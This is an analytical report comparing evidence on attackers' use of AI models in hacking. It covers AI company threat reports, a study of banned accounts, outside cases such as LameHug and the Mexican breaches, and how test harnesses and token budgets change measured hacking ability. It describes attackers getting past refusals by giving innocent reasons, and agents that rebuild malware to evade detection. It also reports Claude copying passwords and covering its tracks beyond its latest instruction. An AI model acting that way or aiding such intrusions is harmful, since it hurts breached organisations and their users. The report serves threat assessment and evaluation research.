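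Google had seen much the same pattern by January. It reported that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, and that together they had used it in every phase of an attack. Google considered this a productivity gain, whereas Anthropic emphasized the number of tactics in its case. Both companies described attackers who asked for advice and carried it out themselves.

The Vietnamese campaign may have done a great deal of harm without an autonomous agent. Anthropic wrote that the attacker "appears to have compromised" major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. It did not explain how it knew, and it used firmer wording for the confirmed intrusions in the espionage campaign. If the assessment is right, a skilled group using AI as an adviser reached important targets over nine months, so the agent in the espionage campaign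 may have increased the attackers' speed more than the range of targets they could reach.

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese attacker based on its methods, targets and use of Chinese. It found both this activity and the extortionist through "ad hoc threat hunting", which presumably means investigators went looking without an automated alert. Anthropic's standard detection systems therefore missed its two most serious hacking cases of that summer, one of them for months, and other companies could have missed similar ones.

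### Why the reports disagreed

The reports disagree partly because they were published at different times. Google's first report came out before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, so it could not have described attackers using that product. But OpenAI's October report came out more than a month after Anthropic's August report and still found no new tactics.

The companies also saw different parts of an attack. Someone who asks a chatbot for a piece of code usually runs it elsewhere, where the company can't see what happens. OpenAI reported that its models had not run any of the tools of one Russian-speaking malware developer, and that it could not verify activity outside its platform. Many of the requests it saw looked harmless, such as converting a program from one format to another. A company sees more when an attacker uses a coding agent, because the result of every command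 goes back to the model through the company's systems. Claude Code let attackers hand over more of the work, but it also gave Anthropic a better view of what they did.

OpenAI's reports don't describe an AI-run break-in, but that is weak evidence that its models played no part in one. Some attackers made themselves hard to track. In a June case, a malware developer used each ChatGPT account for one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account. Others divided their work between AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) noted that attackers may use different AI models at different points in an operation.

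OpenAI's June report described something close to what Anthropic found when it detected the espionage campaign about three months later. A China-linked user had researched how to automate penetration testing by giving a language model the output of a network scan, having it write the next commands and returning their results to it. This is the basic loop of an AI agent. OpenAI did not report that the user had built such a system or attacked anyone with it. It judged that the models had provided nothing unavailable elsewhere, without suggesting that the loop might matter.

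Google's January report looked for activity in the Gemini web app by government-backed groups that Google already tracked. This method would have missed lone criminals like the extortionist, unknown state groups, and anyone who connected to Gemini through other software.

Much of the disagreement arises because the companies asked different questions. OpenAI asked whether its models gave attackers abilities they could not have got from public sources. By that test, the espionage campaign would also have shown nothing new, since the group relied mostly on open-source tools. Anthropic asked who performed the work, and an attacker can hand most of it to a machine without gaining any new ability.

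Anthropic's August report describes a UK-based ransomware seller who did not appear able to write encryption code without Claude, yet sold packages for $400 to $1,200. Criminals could already make ransomware, but the ability was new to this seller. The case is better evidence than the extortion campaign that AI helps unskilled people, although Anthropic identified no victims of the ransomware.

Commercial interest could lead AI companies to overstate or understate how much their models helped attackers. Anthropic gains if customers and governments think its models are powerful and its investigators vigilant. Google and OpenAI gain if people believe their safeguards work, and both emphasised in 2025 that their models had refused clearly malicious requests. But by November, Google was reporting that some state-backed attackers had got help from Gemini by giving an innocent reason for their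 requests, and it had no obvious commercial reason to publish this. Anthropic also admitted that an attacker had used Claude for nine months. Commercial interest probably affected the companies' summaries more than the cases they described. Anthropic's most sober evidence came from a study of its own accounts.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

The study by Guru and colleagues, published in June 2026, is the best available check on whether Anthropic's well-known cases were typical. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned in the year to March 2026. The researchers summarised the activity on each account, extracted the techniques mentioned in the summary and matched them to MITRE's catalogue, producing 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques.

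The accounts are not a random sample. Anthropic had banned more than 832, and the researchers kept those with enough detail to classify. The sample includes only attackers Anthropic caught, and it probably favours those who did more, because an account that Anthropic closed after a few requests would leave little to classify.

Even so, most of these attackers used Claude for preparation. The researchers found that 69 percent had used it to develop tools, mainly malware, and about 65 percent to disguise files or code. Fifty-four accounts, or 6.5 percent of the total, used Claude to move through a victim's network, and this movement made up only 0.7 percent of observations. These figures look much more like what Google and OpenAI reported for 2025 than like the espionage campaign. Anthropic's choice of which cases to publish therefore explains a good part of the contrast.

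The study also tests whether the product explained the difference. Eighty percent of the attackers, about 666 accounts, used Claude Code. At most 54 of them moved through networks, so at least 92 percent had an agent that could run commands and did not use it for this part of an attack. Risk scores were statistically indistinguishable among attackers who used only the chat interface, only Anthropic's programming interface, or only agentic coding tools.

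Access to a coding agent was therefore not enough to make a hacker operate like GTG-1002. The agent still mattered, because the espionage group could not have worked nearly as fast by pasting commands from a chat window. But most attackers who had the agent used it as a programming assistant.

### A rise in risk scores

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100 by adding together an assessment of the attacker, an estimate of how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. They added the parts because a multiplied score would fall to zero whenever one was missing, which would make someone who builds working malware but has no known victim look harmless. The score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

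The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. Anthropic concluded that more attackers were using AI and that their activity was becoming riskier. The larger share supports the claim about risk but does not show that there were more attackers.

The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. Anthropic was also improving its systems after the August and November cases, and may have become better at catching similar attackers. The techniques changed less. Requests related to finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 percent and those related to automated copying of data by 6.2 percent, while those related to developing tools fell by 12 percent. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves. If many accounts scored close to the boundary between low and medium risk, a modest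 change in behaviour could have moved many of them across it.

The scoring also makes one of the study's main findings partly circular. Accounts that used Claude to move through networks had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts, and the researchers call such movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. But their scoring gives movement through networks one of the highest risk weights, so an attacker who did it would tend to score higher for that reason alone. The change towards work inside networks is more informative than the scores because it does not depend on how Anthropic weighted each activity.

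### Why 30 techniques earned the maximum score

The espionage group used 30 techniques, nearly twice the median, but several accounts that the researchers rated low-risk used more, so counting techniques would not have singled it out. Across the whole study, the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the risk score and accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in scores. The correlation for technical skill was about the same, at 0.28, after the researchers removed skill from the score.

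MITRE's catalogue records what an attacker does, but not whether a human or an AI decided to do it. A hacker who asks Claude how to log in to another machine, then does it by hand, uses the same technique as an agent that tries stolen passwords on every machine it finds. The espionage group's agent ran a command, interpreted the result and chose the next step, and the catalogue had no entry for this process. The Vietnam attacker, who used Claude as an adviser, covered 12 of the 14 tactics and the espionage group covered 13, so the count barely distinguishes the two campaigns.

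Guru and colleagues therefore gave the group a score of 100 for how it combined ordinary techniques. They expect the software around a model to become the main difference between dangerous attackers and the rest, and they have begun discussing new categories with MITRE. Their reading of the case is reasonable, but one group with the top score is not enough to establish a general rule.

The study also describes the group's victims differently from earlier accounts. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that Claude had gained access to major technology corporations and government agencies, while the study refers to "government and critical infrastructure targets" in several countries. The study does not explain the change. The technology companies may count as critical infrastructure, or Anthropic may have learned more.

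### How far the method had spread by September 2026

Anthropic claimed in its September 2026 report that the espionage group's operating model had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". The report covers activity the company disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026. Two of its cases, one involving a suspected state spy and the other a lone activist, illustrate the claim.

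The spying case involved a Russian-speaking actor that Anthropic labels GTG-20006 and links to the known group Midnight Blizzard. The actor used AI at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Agents also monitored whether security products had detected the actor's malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. The person in charge intervened mostly to refine the instructions for these processes.

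Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations in the actor's planning, reconnaissance and live operations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the campaign as having "hit" more than 20 government and defence organisations, but Anthropic's figure includes some that the actor had only planned to attack. The actor did break into a North African government technology authority and take a database with more than 300,000 national identity records.

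Security companies commonly defend against malware by learning to recognise a malicious program and blocking it everywhere. Agents that repair their own malware could weaken this defence. Anthropic wrote that capable attackers could "at least in theory" now change their programs faster than defenders can recognise them. It did not report how often the agents succeeded or how long a repaired version kept working.

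The activist, whom Anthropic labels GTG-50029, was a French speaker who targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. With Claude's help, the activist developed an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, and it worked on at least four sites. The activist also took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns.

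Anthropic concluded that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The case is consistent with that but does not prove it, because the activist also built a scanning program and a framework for managing several agents, and Anthropic did not establish how much of this the person could have done without Claude. Finding a new flaw is impressive for one person, but nothing in the report indicates that the targets were as well defended as a defence ministry.

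The claim about "every class" also doesn't mean that most attackers in each class work this way. Anthropic warned that its published cases "aren't typical misuse". Even among these, it said only that AI carried out or directed the work in most of the cyber operations. The study of banned accounts covers a period that overlaps the report's by about four months, and it found that most attackers still used Claude to prepare. The two documents are compatible if some states, criminals and lone activists were using the method by 2026 but it remained uncommon in each group.

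The September cases also show a growing gap in what the companies can see. The activist ran the campaign for a month using only stolen access keys, mixing the requests with those of the keys' owners. Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal collective used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In such cases, a company's records attribute the attack to an innocent customer.

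## Evidence found outside the AI companies

When attackers use stolen access keys, an AI company's records link the activity to the wrong customer, and outsiders can't inspect those records. Security firms, governments and victims can instead examine evidence left on the attackers' own servers and on the machines they break into.

### Whether anyone has confirmed the two campaigns

As far as the public record shows, no government or security firm has confirmed either 2025 campaign from its own evidence. No victim has come forward, and nobody has publicly tied a particular break-in to GTG-2002 or GTG-1002.

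MITRE's catalogue entry on the espionage campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, repeats Anthropic's claim of about 30 targets in the same four sectors without checking it. The entry calls the group "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than the "high confidence" that Anthropic announced in 2025. The security company Check Point notes in its *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) that only Anthropic's own monitoring detected the activity.

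University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* gives one reason for the lack of reports from outside Anthropic. Anthropic published no technical traces, so defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. Organisations that Anthropic notified may have kept quiet to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits.

Even a victim that came forward could confirm only part of Anthropic's account. Its logs might show that someone logged in with a stolen password, but not whether a person or Claude chose that password. Checking Anthropic's claim about autonomy would require matching a victim's logs with Anthropic's records of the same commands, and nobody has published such a match. The lack of confirmation is therefore weak evidence that the campaigns did not happen, but it leaves Anthropic as the only source for what Claude did in them.

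### What attackers leave behind

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Malware that calls a model | Which model it uses and what it asks for | How many machines it reached, or whether the model's answers worked |
| A server the attacker left open | Prompts, plans, stolen files and notes on failures | Work done elsewhere, or anything about attackers who secure their servers |
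| Victims' logs | What happened on the network, and when | Who or what decided on each step |

Malware is the easiest of these to verify, because any analyst with a copy can read the instructions inside it. An attacker's exposed server can reveal far more, but only careless attackers leave their servers exposed, so this evidence probably makes attackers who use AI look less skilled than they are.

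Victims' logs provide the weakest evidence of AI's role in an attack. Sysdig's researchers had to infer its role in the November 2025 cloud intrusion from the attacker's speed, coding style and odd mistakes. Check Point Research describes a flaw in LMDeploy, a program for running language models, that attackers exploited within 12 hours of its announcement, although no attack code was public. According to Check Point, this is consistent with attackers using AI to turn the announcement into an exploit, but a skilled person might also manage that in 12 hours.

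Check Point found that every operation in its digest came to light through the attacker's carelessness or an AI company's monitoring, not through the victims' defences.

### LameHug

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails sent from hijacked accounts by people posing as ministry officials (The Hacker News, 2025). A week later, almost six weeks before Anthropic published the extortion case, CERT-UA announced that the emails carried malware that used a language model. Attackers used the malware, called LAMEHUG, against the security and defense sector (CERT-UA, *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software*, 2025). CERT-UA linked it to the Russian state group APT28 with medium confidence.

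LameHug is the malware that Google described in November 2025 as APT28's tool against Ukraine. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that it arrived in an archive disguised as a ministry document, had two variants that stole data in different ways, and sent its requests to Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open-weight model, through Hugging Face's online service.

MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) describes LAMEHUG as the first known malware to build AI directly into its attack, generating commands "in real time", though from fixed requests. This may help the attacker because the file contains no finished commands for security software to recognise, although the software could recognise the fixed requests.

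The emails show that the attackers tried to reach Ukrainian officials, but they don't show how many machines ran the malware. A copy of the program can't show how often the model returned a faulty command.

LameHug also shows why autonomy is a poor measure of what AI contributes. It needs no human approval while it runs, so it takes less human attention than the espionage group's framework did, but the model doesn't choose targets or react to obstacles.

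### The firewall break-ins

Amazon's threat intelligence team described a much larger operation in February 2026. An attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, which protect company networks, in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that the attacker left AI-generated attack plans, victims' settings and source code on a server that anyone could open. Amazon judged the attacker to be a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium technical skill, probably seeking money.

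Amazon saw no sign that the attacker exploited flaws in the firewalls. The attacker's software searched for login pages exposed to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords on accounts with no second login check. The attacker then copied the firewalls' settings, which contained passwords for the networks behind them. The attacker took complete password databases from several organisations and went after backup servers, a common step before ransomware. Some organisations owned several of the 600 firewalls, so there were fewer victims than firewalls. Amazon did not say how many networks the attacker entered beyond the firewall.

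The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, which Amazon did not name. The attacker used one to write tools and plans, and another for help inside particular networks. In one case the attacker submitted a victim's full internal layout, including working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach systems that the existing tools could not. The AI-written plans included expected success rates and time estimates, and cited academic research on hacking agents.

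Amazon's account of the failures is the most detailed in any of these cases. The attacker's notes list software that had already been fixed, closed connections, and flaws that did not apply to the version the victim was running. The attacker couldn't compile custom exploits or repair failed ones, and usually moved on to easier targets. The attacker conceded in the notes that one confirmed victim's important systems were "well-protected". AWS reports that the commands the AI produced were technically accurate, but that the attacker struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan. Anthropic's May 2025 tests showed a similar drop between easy and hard challenges.

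Amazon says AI let the attacker work at a scale that would once have required a larger and more skilled team. There is good evidence that AI helped make the tools, because the server held many programs in several languages with marks of AI-written code, such as comments that only repeat a function's name. The evidence that AI increased the scale of the break-ins is weaker, since programs that try common passwords on thousands of machines existed long before language models. Amazon did not estimate how many firewalls the attacker would have reached without AI.

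Researchers found a similar division of work on another open server. Check Point Research reports that the server's operator ran a scanning platform called Bissa, with more than 900 confirmed break-ins. The operator used Claude Code to understand and repair the scanner's code and to decide which victims mattered most, while the scanner carried out the exploits.

### The Mexican government breaches

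The closest outside match to the two campaigns Anthropic reported comes from Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit's researchers were trying new ways to observe hackers online when they found long conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. Gambit published its findings in February 2026 and a technical report in April.

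According to recovered records summarised by Check Point Research, a single operator broke into nine government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The operator gave Claude 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. Claude Code wrote exploits, mapped the networks and gained higher privileges. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, analysed the stolen data, and its output helped set the tasks for further Claude sessions. Live Science (2026) attributes the breaches to a small group instead of one operator.

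Gambit says the stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records, according to Live Science. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the first figure must include companies, dead people or duplicates. SC Media reports that the tax authority and the national electoral institute dismissed the breach. Both agencies had reason to minimize it, while Gambit had reason to exaggerate because it released the research alongside news of $61 million in funding.

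According to a press report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Claude first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied, and Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved. An outside firm and the AI company therefore both had evidence that someone was misusing Claude, which no one can show for the 2025 campaigns. Neither has established how much data left the agencies.

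The recovered records also allow a rough comparison with Anthropic's estimate that people did 10 to 20 percent of the work in the espionage campaign. If each prompt and each command counts as one step, the 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands in Mexico give a human share of 17 percent. But the operator sent an average of about 121 prompts per agency, whereas Anthropic counted four to six human decisions per hacking campaign. Prompts and decisions are not equivalent, because a prompt can be a small correction and software may have written some of the prompts. Even so, an operator with a 17 percent share could have steered the work constantly.

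Claude sometimes went beyond its latest instruction. After taking over a civil registry server, it copied stored passwords and covered its tracks, though the operator had not asked for either in that session. Check Point notes that these steps matched techniques in a file of standing instructions the operator had given Claude, so it may have been following those.

#### The attempt on a water utility

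One victim was a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos, an industrial security company, helped Gambit investigate and studied more than 350 recovered files, mostly AI-written scripts. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* concludes that Claude carried out most of the technical work in the intrusion. Dragos and Gambit studied the same files, so the report does not independently confirm where they came from.

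The operator had asked Claude to explore the utility's office network and, according to Dragos, had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Claude found a server linking the office network to the systems that monitor and control the utility's equipment, and identified it as a potentially valuable target. It read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the operator reached the control systems.

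Claude picked out a target that the operator had not asked for, which goes further than working from a list of targets supplied by a person. But the operator had already entered the network, and Claude's method was ordinary password guessing. Claude's programming was more impressive. It wrote a 17,000-line attack program with 49 modules and kept revising it when something failed. It also turned a basic program for controlling hijacked machines into a far more capable one within two days. Dragos says such work would traditionally take days or weeks, but it had no comparison group to measure the time saved.

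### Verizon's breach records

These cases show what AI can contribute to an intrusion, but not how often it does. The best-known source on breaches in general is the yearly report by the American telecommunications company Verizon. Its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 31,000 security incidents between October 2024 and November 2025, of which over 22,000 were confirmed breaches. Almost a hundred organisations contributed data, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins.

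The report's main findings on attackers' use of AI come from Verizon's work with Anthropic, not from those breaches. In *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, the blogger jcmunera (2026) writes that they are based on 793 actors whom Anthropic had penalised for misusing Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. Guru and colleagues confirm that Anthropic shared some results of its study of 832 banned accounts with Verizon. Verizon's report and Anthropic's study therefore largely describe the same attackers, so their agreement does not independently confirm Anthropic's findings.

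Verizon's section also measures how new the attackers' requests were. For each technique that an actor asked about, the analysts counted the known malicious programs that used it. The median was 55, and less than 2.5 percent of the 9,897 observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Fewer than 1 percent of the actors received a high or critical risk rating. In the passage that jcmunera quotes, Verizon concludes that AI is mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". Like a count of techniques, this measure of novelty would not have singled out the espionage group.

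The breach records are independent of Anthropic but provide little evidence about AI. Software flaws became the most common way in, at 31 percent of breaches, while stolen passwords fell to 13 percent. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) presents this next to the claim that AI has cut the time attackers need from months to hours. But the median organisation also had 50 percent more critical flaws to fix than a year earlier, and the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Those changes could explain much of the rise in breaches through software flaws, even if AI played no part.

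The records are more useful as a comparison for the extortion campaign. Verizon found that 69 percent of ransomware victims did not pay and the median payment was $139,875. The extortionist demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, so the lower demands were in line with the median payment and the highest were over three times as much.

### The same work, with more human direction

In the outside cases, AI did much the same kinds of work as in the two campaigns Anthropic reported. In Mexico, models explored networks, wrote attack tools and sorted stolen data, as Claude had done for the extortionist. Check Point Research also describes EvilTokens, a criminal service that uses models to search up to 5,000 stolen emails at a time for account numbers and payment deadlines. The extortionist used Claude in a similar way to read financial records.

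AI did less in the firewall case, where it wrote plans and programs but, according to Amazon, couldn't get the attacker past the points where they were stuck. LameHug is a different kind of case because the model is one component of an ordinary malicious program and doesn't manage an attack.

None of these cases shows an agent working for hours between a handful of approvals, which made the espionage campaign unusual. The Mexican operator came closest but sent over a thousand prompts. Outsiders might never see a campaign like the espionage group's, because operators that careful would be unlikely to leave their files on an open server. The Mexican breaches also began after Anthropic had published both cases, possibly with newer models, so they make its account more believable but don't confirm what Claude did in September 2025. The outside evidence therefore supports Anthropic's description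 of the tasks Claude performed but doesn't establish how little the people did.

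## Attackers' agent frameworks compared with evaluators' test harnesses

Claude models lost track of their plans after small setbacks in the pre-release tests, but by Anthropic's account, Claude worked for hours between human approvals in the espionage campaign. The model may well have been the same in both cases, so part of the difference probably comes from differences between the evaluators' test harness and the attackers' framework.

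### What each side gave the model

The table compares the May 2025 tests described in Anthropic's Claude 4 system card with the company's November account of the campaign.

| | Anthropic's tests, May 2025 | The espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | One model, able to run several command-line sessions | Many Claude sub-agents, each with a small task |
| Tools | A code editor, a command line and standard security tools | Similar tools, plus links to a web browser, code analysis and a way to confirm that an exploit worked |
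| Time | No limit given in the system card | One to six hours per stage in Anthropic's two examples |
| Memory between sessions | None described | Written records that let an attack resume days later |
| Human help | None | Perhaps four to six decisions per hacking campaign |
| Targets | One challenge at a time | Roughly 30 organisations, several at once |
| After a failure | Up to 30 tries at the same challenge, without penalty | Freedom to try another organisation, at some risk of detection |
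| Way in | Certain to exist | Unknown |
| Defenders | None | Whatever each organisation had |

The attackers' and evaluators' setups differ least in their tools. According to Guru and colleagues, the group ran Claude Code on a version of Linux made for security testing, and Anthropic used the same version for its challenges. The group's 30 techniques were also ordinary, so better tools are unlikely to explain much.

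Splitting the work among several agents can reduce how much each one has to keep track of. Accumulated output probably made it harder for models to keep to a plan in the Carnegie Mellon tests, but a sub-agent that only checks whether a password works has little output to process. Several agents can also attack several organisations at once, which increases the number of attempts but not the chance that any one attempt succeeds.

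Time matters because longer tasks need more computing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A test with a fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Written records help in a similar way to a longer time limit, because an agent that resumes an attack does not have to rediscover what an earlier agent found.

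A test counts a stalled run as a failure, while the espionage group's operators could get one moving again.

Anthropic had anticipated this kind of arrangement in outline. One danger listed in its May card was elite groups running many more operations in parallel, "possibly assisted by an expert-distilled harness", meaning software that incorporates specialists' knowledge. Of the dangers listed, this came closest to the espionage campaign, but the card gave no scores for Opus 4 with such software.

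### Thirty targets instead of one

A benchmark score measures the share of tasks an agent solves, not how many organisations it would breach in a campaign. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of breaking into any organisation it attacks, and it attacks 30 independently. It would break into 3 on average, and its chance of breaking into at least one would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. The same agent would score about 10 percent on a benchmark that gave it one try at each of many equally hard puzzles.

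An agent that succeeds in about 10 percent of independent tries would score about 96 percent under Anthropic's 30-try rule, which matches its chance of breaching at least one of 30 similar targets. Estimating how many organisations will be breached requires the single-try score.

The example is not an estimate for the real campaign, although its result of three is close to the "as many as four" intrusions that The Wall Street Journal reported. The real targets varied in difficulty and were not independent, and both facts change the result. The next table shows three invented sets of 30 targets with the same average success rate.

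| Invented assumption | Average number of break-ins | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Each target has its own separate 10 percent chance | 3 | 96% |
| All targets share one obstacle, which the agent overcomes 10 percent of the time | 3 | 10% |
| Three targets are wide open and 27 are impossible | 3 | 100% |

The average number of break-ins is three whether or not the outcomes are connected, because averages add up. But the chance of at least one break-in ranges from 10 to 100 percent, depending on how the outcomes are connected.

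In the campaign Anthropic reported, the attackers used the same framework against all 30 targets, so an obstacle that stopped them at one organisation would often have stopped them at others. Some organisations must have been much easier to enter than others. People also chose the targets, the attackers could return to the same organisation more than once, and Anthropic may have closed accounts before some attacks had finished. Four intrusions among 30 targets therefore don't mean that Claude had a 13 percent chance of breaking into a typical organisation.

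The extortionist, who could attack whichever organisation looked weakest, also benefited more than the spies from being able to fail and move on. A spy who wants a particular ministry's files gains little from breaking into a chemical company instead. For opportunistic crime, a model's results on the easiest challenges are therefore probably a better guide than its average score.

### Studies that held the model fixed

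If the model and the harness both change, it is impossible to tell which one changed the score. Several studies have kept the model the same and varied the harness.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, on 36 puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students. With one try per puzzle, it solved 58 percent. They then used up to eight hours of computing on a single high-end chip, costing less than $36, for methods such as extra tries, longer runs and letting the model revise its approach after a failure. The score rose by more than 40 percent, from 58 percent to above 81 percent.

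Part of that gain comes from a difference in scoring, because the 58 percent is for a single try, while the best scores count a puzzle as solved if any of several tries succeeded. Extra tries and longer runs brought diminishing returns, and in long runs the agent sometimes repeated the same command without making progress.

Wei and colleagues also doubt that attackers could get the whole gain in practice. Someone studying a copy of a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like, but a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and the target may record every attempt. For such targets, they allowed only one try, so the attacker had to make any improvements beforehand, which took more computing. The espionage group faced both situations, because Claude could write an exploit in private but had to test it against the victim's systems.

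#### Larger token budgets

AISI and Irregular each ran their private hacking tasks with far larger budgets than usual. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, models solved about 8 percent of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10 and none cost more than $60, so a state-backed group could easily afford such runs. (AISI's remark that a model with 5 percent success at 2 million tokens "might reach 30%" at 50 million is an illustration and not a result.)

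The effect on AISI's 80 percent time horizons was larger. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million, and the best models' horizons rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure probably exceeds what the tasks can measure, because in May AISI estimated the longest task in its suite at 12 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend was also about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. Estimates of how fast AI hacking improves therefore depend partly on the evaluator's token budget.

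These gains probably apply less to the models of 2025. AISI wrote that until November of that year extra budget had rarely changed results, because many models lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found some improvement even in older models. It tested ten models, the oldest from April 2025, on 71 puzzles, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress before 100 million tokens, and the researchers suspect that it had reached the limits of its ability.

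Sonnet 4.5 was stronger than the models the espionage group could have used. If it stalled on an undefended network however many tokens it was given, tokens alone would probably not have been enough for its predecessors to complete a whole intrusion. Dividing the work into small tasks and having people restart it may have mattered more. However, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier AISI study, reported no plateau among seven models released up to February 2026. The two analyses may define a plateau differently.

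*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) found that models that used more tokens did not reliably do better at hacking. Ten models attempted ten challenges, with average use ranging from 8.8 million to 58.1 million tokens per run, and the best model completed only 35 percent of the checkpoints on average. This compares different models, so it does not contradict AISI's result, which came from giving the same model more tokens. But a weak agent can use many tokens without making progress. In programming tests, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that a model's median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as its median successful one.

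#### Different software around the model

The evidence on how much software matters is harder to reconcile. In the Carnegie Mellon study, Claude Sonnet 4 reached a target on 37 of 40 networks with the researchers' software layer and on 3 without it. Other comparisons are weaker or show smaller differences. The agent that the *Cybench* team built in 2024 stopped after 15 rounds and kept only the last three in memory, and its best model solved 17.5 percent of the puzzles. In a joint test by the American and British AI safety institutes, an agent with different software and a limit of 100 rounds solved 26.5 percent. But the institutes tested a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under different conditions, so the comparison can't show how much the software contributed. In the Stanford test on a university network, GPT-5 produced six valid findings with the researchers' own agent and four with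 each of two others.

The harness's measured effect varies across programming tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of tasks in one standard harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. Both attackers used Claude Code. But in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which compared three models in three harnesses, the harness explained 0.3 percent of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7 percent and the task 32 percent.

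A difference between harnesses measured on one model may not hold on another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which tested programming, found that no harness led consistently across models. Irregular saw something similar in its hacking tests when it told Claude models to run several commands in each turn. Opus 4 did so and got more information about the target system, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ran only two or three simple commands.

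These results may differ because the software does different amounts of the job. The programming studies mostly swap one general-purpose harness for another, and both leave the model to solve the problem. The Carnegie Mellon layer did the part that models found hardest, so it should raise scores much more.

The espionage group's framework seems to lie in between, because it organised the work but, by Anthropic's account, left Claude to write and test its own exploits. The group's gain from its software was therefore probably between the lower gains measured in programming tests and the higher gain in the 37-to-3 result.

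### Frameworks that anyone can download

In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that public frameworks such as PentAGI, which runs AI agents for security testing, reproduce "much of the same scaffolding" the espionage group had built. It added that these frameworks effectively automate each step of an attack for anyone who downloads them.

Anthropic did not measure how well these frameworks perform or say how many of its cases involved one. A downloaded framework may also work poorly with a model it wasn't designed for. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a programming comparison in which the same harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one. Adapting the software to the job still takes some skill or a capable model.

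Evaluators can download the same software as attackers, which changes what counts as a fair test. In 2025 an evaluator could defend testing a model with only a command line because few attackers would build anything better. Once a framework is free, few attackers have a reason to go without one, so a test with only a command line represents a situation that is becoming less common. Guru and colleagues expected the software around a model to separate the most dangerous attackers from the rest, but public frameworks may weaken that prediction, since software that everyone has can't separate them for long.

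### How a harness can flatter a model

Everything so far suggests that tests understate what an attacker can do with a model, but tests are also easier than real attacks in some ways. Every puzzle has a solution, whereas a real network may have no weakness the agent can reach. AISI calculates the cost per success by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. It expects this figure to rise again at very large budgets, when extra tokens only prolong runs that would fail anyway. On real targets, an attacker would also pay for runs against systems with no way in.

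In the hacking tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the software also gave the model feedback on whether it had succeeded. The researchers could not measure how much this helped, because they had no hacking runs without it. In their other tests, repeated answers to difficult exam questions added 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 without. Feedback made no significant difference on command-line tasks, which resemble hacking more closely and where an agent can often check its own work, as an intruder can by trying a password. A spy's agent gets no such confirmation when it judges the value of a stolen document, so feedback may inflate scores most for the work that follows a break-in, if evaluators ever include it when testing that work.

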